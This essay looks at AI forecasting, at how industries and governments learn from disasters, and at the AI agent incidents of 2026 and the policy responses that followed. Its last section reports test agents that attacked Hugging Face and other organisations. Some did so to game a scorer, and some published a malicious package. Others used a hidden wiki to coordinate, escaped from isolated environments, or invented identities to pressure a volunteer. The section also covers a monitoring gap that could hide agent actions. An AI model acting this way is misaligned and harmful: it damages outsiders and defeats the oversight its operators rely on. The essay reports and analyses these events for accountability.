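Optimists and pessimists about AI have both often predicted advances too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. That year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000, and saw that people might have trouble controlling it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but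 hospitals still need radiologists.

Some forecasts of harm have also been premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Later models made such text easy to mass-produce, so the warning may have been early rather than false. It is generally hard to tell an early AI forecast from a false one, because if the forecast gives no date, the harm could still come. The Y2K warnings did give a date, so everyone knew by mid-January 2000 whether computers had failed.

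More recently, careful forecasters have made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent, and the best model reached 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that produced the 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction that Véliz discusses. Its superforecasters, people chosen for their forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its specialists in AI and other fields gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

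*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came closer to what happened. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, while most of their other predictions were on schedule. They graded their own work, but the predictions were specific enough for others to check.

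### From capability to catastrophe

In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems kill nearly everyone. The grading did not cover that ending, and getting the early part roughly right is only weak evidence for it. Very capable AI would lead to catastrophe only if the systems also acted against people's interests or obeyed someone who did, people failed to stop them, and the harm was too great to recover from.

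Suppose two people are both certain that such systems will arrive. One gives each of the three further steps a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, and the other gives each 10 per cent. The first therefore puts the chance of catastrophe at 12.5 per cent and the second at 0.1 per cent, although they agree about capabilities. Similarly, Hinton was right that AI would become very good at reading scans, but his forecast about radiologists was wrong because he misjudged what hospitals would do with it.

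The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament forecasts that had come due and found no clear link between people's accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was. Accuracy about the near future therefore doesn't help us judge whether the danger is large or small. But anyone who rated the risk low because they expected slow progress now has less reason to do so and should raise their estimate.

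Evidence about the later steps would help more than another forecast of test scores. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant because OpenAI's agents did something nobody had authorised and the company took days to notice. But its victims could recover, so it is much weaker evidence about the chance of harm too great to undo.

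## Whether disasters lead to lasting improvement

After a disaster, people know the danger was real. If organisations learn from the disaster, the same kind of accident should become rarer and stay rare. Researchers can test this in industries where accidents happen often enough to count. Their results are more encouraging than most inquiry reports, but some depend on a doubtful method.

### Rockets and airlines

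Rocket launches are a good subject because failures are common and hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the records of organisations that launch rockets into orbit to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures changed the chance that its next launch would fail. Past failures lowered that chance, while past successes made little difference. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their sample covered more than 4,600 launches, 426 of them failures, in nine countries from 1957 to 2004.

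They also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, organisations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

Organizations learned less from small failures than from large ones. Desai gives the example of the space shuttle *Atlantis* in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Insulation broke off and damaged one of the shuttle's rocket boosters, but the mission succeeded and NASA hardly investigated. After insulation destroyed *Columbia*, investigators recommended 29 changes.

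In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They compared each airline's rate of these events with its record over the previous three years. Each additional event in those three years was associated with a later rate only about 0.04 lower per 100,000 departures, when the average was about 4. The variety of causes within each event mattered much more. Airlines whose past events were one standard deviation more varied in this way had a later rate that was lower by 0.88, or about a fifth of the average.

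Haunschild and Sullivan think that when an accident has a single obvious cause, managers are tempted to blame the pilot and stop investigating. An airline executive told them about two seemingly unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The airline realised only when it looked for a link that the pilot and the mechanics had all been in a hurry, because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

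Alternatively, an airline may keep having the same accident because it is bad at fixing problems, in which case the sameness would result from poor learning rather than cause it. Haunschild and Sullivan got the same result when they compared each airline only with its own past, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Whether organisations learn as much from others' failures as from their own seems to depend on the organisation. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with simple fleets benefited from the variety of their own accidents. Airlines with complicated fleets did not, but they became safer as the industry gained experience. The study can't separate the effect of other airlines' accidents from that of better aircraft. Haunschild and Sullivan also mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflectors in 1995, but Air France had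 still not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

Rocket makers have the same trouble. The Space Review describes a wiring fault that led engineers to inspect existing boosters, run tests and develop special tools to protect the wires, but the same fault happened again twelve years later.

### A flaw in the method

Researchers who interview people inside organisations tend to find much less learning than those who analyse records. Executives told Amy Edmondson of Harvard that perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of the failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that people treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. This discourages staff from reporting failures.

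*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* suggests that the disagreement is partly due to a common statistical method, which predicts each outcome from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. The paper tested the method on 1,000 sets of 1,000 random outcomes. Every outcome had a fixed 1 per cent chance of failure, so no learning was possible, yet the results nearly always showed strong evidence of learning from failure.

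This is because every stretch between two failures is by definition a run of successes that ends in a failure. The count of successes rises within each stretch until the failure, so success seems to make failure more likely. In the method's results, past failures then necessarily appear to make failure less likely again.

They also tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. The method again indicated learning, but only about half as much as it did in random data. When they instead looked at what followed each death, they found that the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, slightly more likely to die.

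The critics say that Madsen and Desai's rocket study and Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study both use methods of this kind. They reanalysed neither, and they say their own results don't necessarily refute either study. The rocket study looks more vulnerable to the criticism because it depends on comparing past successes with past failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the last three years in their main results, which is close to the remedy the critics recommend, and their most interesting finding concerns the variety of causes, not the number of accidents.

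### The aftermath of Three Mile Island

Better evidence comes from American nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to demand better control rooms and training and to inspect plants more closely. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years because it considered them unsafe. The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and tells each member what has gone wrong at the others' plants. Every American company running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. The industry went from 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

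In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) asked whether safety improved as a result. Meltdowns are too rare to use as a measure of safety, so they counted unplanned outages, when a plant has to stop because something has gone wrong. Most of these begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment and can lead to further failures. They followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991, and estimated the risk of an unplanned outage while a plant was running, allowing for how recently it had been refuelled and how long its last stoppage had lasted.

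Average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. Plants usually improve with age, but the improvement normally slows after about a decade. Here it sped up at about the time the larger reforms took effect.

The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Of the 15 riskiest, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 least risky. Some of this is probably luck, since a plant that has had a few unusually bad years will tend to do better anyway. David and colleagues reject that explanation because the best plants did not get worse. In their table, however, the only three plants whose estimated risk rose were among the six with the lowest initial risk, though none of the increases was statistically significant. Luck may therefore have exaggerated the difference between good and bad plants, but it can't explain why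 average risk halved.

The choice of measure is a bigger weakness, because a plant can run smoothly for years and still have a dangerous flaw. Before the accident, the plant with the lowest measured risk was the other reactor at Three Mile Island, which had the same kind of faulty valve as the reactor that melted.

The improvement lasted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007. But the industry did not stay alert to every danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an accident like Three Mile Island had nearly happened in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water. The regulator had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run for another six weeks. The Nation's *After Three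 Mile Island* argues that the safety culture built after 1979 declined once Congress turned against strict regulation in the 1990s.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seems to have worked partly because nuclear companies knew, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. Insurers also used INPO's ratings, so companies paid higher premiums for badly run plants. Few other industries have as strong a reason to care how their competitors behave.

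### Why flying became so safe

Commercial aviation has the best record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation explain part of this, but the industry also learned to share bad news.

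On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning other airlines' pilots. In 1976, NASA began to run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA was a good choice because it has no power to punish pilots, and those who report an honest mistake usually escape punishment.

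Who investigates also matters. The National Transportation Safety Board has been fully independent of the American regulator since 1975. It can't make rules, but the government must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Unlike a British public inquiry, the board still exists when the next accident happens. If the board concludes that a type of aircraft has a dangerous fault, the regulator can order every airline to fix it.

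Aviation comes close to the trial and error that Wildavsky recommended, because it has many small failures for each large one. The nine largest American airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996, according to Haunschild and Sullivan, and few of these killed anyone. But airlines could learn from them only because a central authority collected the reports and enforced the remedies, a condition that Wildavsky's admirers tend to leave out.

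Even this system can miss a warning. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people in the first major crash of an American airline since 2009. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come closer than they should near that airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years, including 85 times when they came very close. The regulator had this information, but nobody had acted on it.

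### Focusing events and policy windows

Airlines and power companies can change their own practices, but reducing many dangers requires a new law. Political scientists call a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda a focusing event. Most focusing events don't lead to a new law. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). People must recognise a problem, somebody must have a workable solution ready, and politics must be favourable, for example because the public mood has changed or a new party has taken office. Kingdon called the short period when all three conditions are met a policy window.

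The American drug law of 1962 fits this pattern well. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. Doctors in Europe had given pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. *The Washington Post* told her story in July 1962, and less than three months later President Kennedy signed a stronger version of Kefauver's bill.

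However, the solution that was ready didn't quite match the problem. The new law mainly required companies to prove their drugs worked, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and a law passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people in 1937 already required evidence of safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably more effective, although other researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes. The law also strengthened safety testing and required patients' consent to trials, and today hardly any country would let a company sell a drug without showing that it works.

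Reforms that follow a disaster do not always address its cause. After a 2009 airline crash near Buffalo, New York, Congress required co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, although both pilots in the crash had more than that. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes a case where the response had even less to do with the disaster. European opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply after mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering. AI Impacts has limited confidence in some of its examples. A frightened public may support whatever proposal campaigners have ready.

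Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, tested the effect of focusing events by comparing whole series of disasters. In *After Disaster* (1997), he found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention because an organised group of engineers and scientists had been asking for it. Hurricanes had no such group, so Congress mostly discussed relief. Oil spills had attracted attention for years with little result until the *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a long deadlock in Congress. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners pay more for spills and gradually required double hulls on tankers.

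In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland warned that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned from a disaster, because people may have wanted the law for other reasons and only used the disaster to get it. He later called many official reports on lessons "fantasy documents" because their main purpose is to show that the government has done something.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how governments changed regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It finds that their responses varied: sometimes they wrote stricter rules, sometimes they reorganised the regulator, and sometimes they did very little. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the American government split up an agency that had both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety.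 But Congress passed no major law on drilling safety.

Even a major law can later be weakened. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States imposed strict new rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Chatham House, a London think tank, attributes the quick response partly to central banks and regulators that already existed and only needed more power. But in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which changed the assumptions in its model when it disliked the results, had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in 2023, which put it below the new threshold.

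### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the ozone layer

International agreements are harder to reach, because no government can impose one on the others. The Three Mile Island accident led to none. Very little radiation escaped and it did no measurable harm abroad, so other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants instead.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries deal with them. This was fast for the Cold War. The fallout had crossed many borders, its source was clear, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where the negotiations took place. In the previous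 two years the agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which its members could build on.

But these were the easiest things to agree on. Neither convention required anyone to build a safer reactor. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on nuclear safety until 1994, and it still left each country to supervise its own plants.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl. An earthquake cut off the plant's power supply, and a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for flooded the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster". The plant's owner, Tepco, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of almost 16 metres was possible, but had decided to study the matter further. France had already strengthened its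 flood defences after a storm flooded part of its Blayais nuclear plant in 1999.

The international response to the Fukushima accident was a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed requiring countries to bring old reactors closer to modern safety standards, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration that was also non-binding. Most of the harm had stayed in Japan, and the obvious gap that Chernobyl had revealed, the lack of any duty to warn neighbouring countries, had already been closed. Japan changed much more, shutting down all its reactors for a time and replacing a regulator that had been too close to the industry.

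The response to ozone depletion shows that a quick agreement can need years of preparation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in aerosols and refrigerators, would damage the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, set binding cuts that governments could tighten later and limited trade with countries that stayed out. The world has since phased out about 98 per cent of these chemicals relative to 1990 levels.

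When negotiators met in 1987 to agree the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet proved that chlorofluorocarbons had caused the ozone hole, which gets most of the credit for the treaty. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, had come out in favour of international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. If DuPont had not changed its position, the hole might only have led to more research.

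These cases suggest that international agreements follow a disaster when the harm crosses borders, the cause is clear, a trusted body already exists, a remedy is available and the main governments expect to gain. Chatham House draws a similar list from other crises, and adds that the harm should fall on the major powers about equally, so that none can blame another. Covid-19 met only some of these conditions. It spread worldwide and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disagreed about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

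### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

Britain had several chances to learn before the Grenfell Tower fire. In 1999 a fire spread up the outside of a block of flats in Irvine, Scotland, and killed a man. A House of Commons committee then warned that the government should not wait for many deaths before making cladding safer. Scotland tightened its building rules in 2005, but England did not. In 2001 the British government paid for a test of the kind of cladding that later covered Grenfell. The cladding burned so violently that the test had to be stopped early, and the government kept the result confidential.

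When Lakanal House caught fire in 2009, the fire service's policy there, as in most British tower blocks, was for residents to stay in their flats, because each flat was supposed to contain a fire until firefighters put it out. The fire spread anyway, and people died after control-room staff had told them to stay. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to clarify its guidance on fire safety in buildings and the London Fire Brigade to improve its training. The government promised to review the guidance but had not finished four years later.

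On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower reached the cladding and climbed to the roof within about half an hour. The fire brigade kept advising residents to stay in their flats for about an hour longer than the inquiry thought it should have, and 72 people died. The inquiry's final report, in 2024, also blamed manufacturers who had misled customers about how their products behaved in fires. So the coroner's recommendations might not have prevented the fire even if the government had acted on them. Better training alone could probably have saved some of the people who followed the advice to stay.

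The government acted much faster after these 72 deaths than after the six at Lakanal House. In 2018 it banned combustible materials on the outside of new tall blocks of flats, and in 2022 Parliament passed a law that created a regulator for such buildings. Removing the old cladding has been much slower, because it costs billions of pounds, and owners, builders and the government have argued about who should pay.

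Nobody knows what share of inquiry recommendations governments carry out, because hardly anyone checks. The Institute for Government found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 British public inquiries between 1990 and 2017. Even with more checking, the share would be hard to measure, because a recommendation to "review" something is much easier to complete than one to rebuild something, and some recommendations don't deserve to be carried out.

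*Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises*, by the political scientist Alastair Stark (2018), concluded that inquiries in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had changed policy more than people usually assume, often through officials who quietly altered plans and procedures. After bushfires killed 173 people in 2009, the Australian state of Victoria appointed an independent monitor, who reported publicly on each of the recommendations of the inquiry into the fires, and the government carried out most of them.

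### The *Eastland*

Acting on the lesson of a disaster can also do harm. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and campaigners demanded boats for everybody. An American law of March 1915 required more lifeboats on passenger ships, including Great Lakes ships, which sailed in shallower water and closer to help. A Great Lakes shipping manager had told Congress that some of these ships would "turn turtle", or capsize, with so much extra weight on their upper decks.

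The *Eastland*, a Chicago excursion steamer, was unstable and had nearly capsized in 1904. In July 1915 its owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, partly to carry more passengers. On 24 July, with about 2,500 people on board for a company outing, it rolled over while still tied to the dock. The disaster killed 844 people, including more passengers than had died on the *Titanic*.

The historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland* (1995) that the extra lifeboats were the deciding factor in the capsizing. They were not the only cause, since the ship was badly designed and had no proper way to measure the water in its ballast tanks. It was reasonable to want more lifeboats on ocean liners, but it was a mistake to apply the rule to ships that faced a different danger without first checking that they could carry the weight. Testing the *Eastland*'s stability after adding the boats would have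 been easy, but the law did not require it and nobody did it.

### Where learning lasted

Where improvements lasted, somebody usually stayed on to maintain them. INPO still inspects nuclear plants, and the American safety board still follows up on its recommendations. Taiwan's hospitals had to show every year that they met the requirements adopted after SARS. A British public inquiry depends on others to do this work. However, a permanent body isn't enough. The regulators of Davis-Besse and Reagan National Airport both had the relevant information beforehand, and Japan already had a nuclear regulator when the tsunami hit Fukushima.

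Lasting improvement is also more likely when the people who must act would gain from acting or lose from failing to act. Airlines lose passengers after a crash, and DuPont could profit from a ban on CFCs. The owners of Grenfell Tower and the makers of its cladding faced much weaker pressure. These cases support the view that those who profit from a hazard delay action.

The third advantage seems to be frequent small failures. Airlines and nuclear plant operators can learn from events that hurt nobody, and can see within a few years whether a change has worked. Tower block fires and pandemics are rare, so builders and governments have to learn from a few very bad events or from other countries.

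These conclusions are weaker than you would expect from the number of cases, because people who write about learning from disasters pick cases that ended in a famous reform or a famous failure and leave out the many that led to little or no change. For example, the five conditions for international agreements can each be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and three or four well-known disasters are too few to show which conditions matter. Birkland's work is less open to this objection because he studied series of events, not only the famous ones.

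The statistical studies have a similar problem, since organisations that learn badly may go out of business and stop producing data. Haunschild and Sullivan tried to correct for airlines that disappeared. They also had unusually good data from the safety board, which records accidents the same way whether or not they lead to reform. Most fields with rare disasters lack comparable records.

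## What the AI incidents of 2026 have changed so far

Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know from frequent small failures. AI developers began having such failures publicly in 2026, when agents being tested repeatedly attacked outsiders' computers. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. Companies and governments have had about five months to respond, which is long enough for a first, rough comparison of their responses with the five explanations.

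### The incidents

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

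Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details it had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

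Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes, a security executive, also discusses an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and criticises delays in detecting such incidents and telling the victims.

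Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer on an open-source project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

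Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that this isn't a failure rate for the AI products people use. The institute had disabled some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. It also hadn't explicitly told them what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

More cases came out in the autumn. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) notes that the company seems to have known for months before anyone announced it. Other OpenAI agents went beyond their tasks on American government websites. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security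 overhaul* (2026). A public database in Vienna that ITWeb cites lists only 30 incidents with AI agents since 2022. The two counts measure different things, but the gap suggests that outsiders hear about few of these events unless a company looks for them and reports what it finds.

### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI had evidence of a problem about two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May agents used an internal software store to communicate with each other, which nobody had intended. In early July the agents compromised the store and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response.

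The point about hindsight has some merit. OpenAI was running a huge number of agents, and its report describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, as a common problem in training and testing. Staff who often see agents cheat will find another case unremarkable. But Vaughan thought NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings in the same way. To tell an honest failure to spot a signal from the normalization of deviance, we would need to know whether people at OpenAI looked at the May messages and judged them acceptable, or never looked at them. That would take the kind of record that exists for the night before *Challenger*'s last flight.

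The outage is harder to excuse, since it was recent and showed that agents were tampering with the system meant to contain them. Repairing the flaw behind it would not have been enough, because the agents escaped through a different flaw a few days later. OpenAI would have had to ask why its agents kept attacking the store, which is closer to double-loop learning.

Governments had also given a warning. On 1 May CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put the ability to recover ahead of efficiency, as quoted by TinyFish, a software company. The advice was sound, but it was meant for organisations that use agents, not companies that test unreleased ones, and it was general enough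 to fit almost any later accident. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some training after the July attack. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had cut off from it. OpenAI then paused again, until 1 October.

OpenAI spent the pause attacking its own defences with teams of agents. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company reported that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. The agents did find unknown software flaws and ways to escape from the virtual machines that isolate them. OpenAI now trains its most capable models on a stored copy of the web. According to CyberScoop, it has also promised that monitoring tools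 will alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and that work will pause automatically if a problem is not resolved.

The automatic pause resembles the error budgets of internet companies, because OpenAI has decided what will stop the work before a deadline gives anyone a reason to continue. Cutting off internet access loosens the coupling between a training run and the rest of the world, so a mistake during training is less likely to affect outsiders. This is the most substantial change any company has announced, but OpenAI can reverse it whenever it likes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", without explaining what those would be. OpenAI also considers live internet access unnecessary for training, so it may be giving up little.

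No outsider has confirmed that all the repairs work. On 22 October two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI replied that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

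The investigation of the July attack had similar limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. They took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days at its offices and received more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and its own response to the attack was outside their remit. Wijk and colleagues disclosed all this and stated that, apart from removals they noted, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI was far more open than the Coal Board was at Aberfan, but the investigators still needed the company's invitation, unlike American air crash investigators.

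AISI seems to have learned quickly. It contained its incident about an hour after discovering it, published an account on 4 August, and by 1 October had described extra isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs. It had less to lose than a company, since it sells nothing and exists to find such problems.

### The accord and the guidance

On 29 September, after a meeting at the White House, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. It asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess their safety measures, and makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, however, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

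NIST, the American standards agency, published more detailed advice with the NSA and CISA on 16 October, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered the government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The document defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. It doesn't count cases where an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

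The agencies recommend ten practices, from limiting what agents can reach to informing the people affected. They advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their defences, and to restart work after an incident only once they have checked that their monitors and shutdown mechanisms function. The May guidance came earlier, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the agencies' new guidance the first government effort to advise on the risks of AI agents. The new guidance does seem to be the first to give these events an official name, and companies need a category for such events before they can count them.

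The agencies also ask companies to report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that reporting is voluntary, although existing legal duties to report cyber incidents still apply. Voluntary reporting can work, as NASA's system for pilots has shown. But an AI company that reports a near miss has neither the pilots' protection from punishment nor any assurance that a regulator will make other companies fix the same fault. Its report may give evidence to people who want to sue it, while its competitors may leave the fault unfixed.

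### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, members of the House of Representatives had a bill ready that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Sources disagree on the date of the most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives 23 July, the same date as the "kill switch" bill, while *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives June. Either way, its sponsors had probably started on it before the attack, much as Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill prepared when the thalidomide story broke. These are the main bills on dangerous models and agents.

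| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
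| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat) | Have NIST write security standards for organisations that use agents |

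None of them had become law by early December. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance left of action before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed Trump's opposition to regulation as one obstacle.

Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on agent attacks on 30 September, the day after the accord. He argued that an agent is a product, so whoever makes it recklessly should pay for the damage. Most of the other Republicans present worried more about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted compulsory standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor, pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent because legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind. Those laws might therefore not cover attacks that no person intended. He suggested strict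 liability, under which a developer would pay for damage even if it had not been careless.

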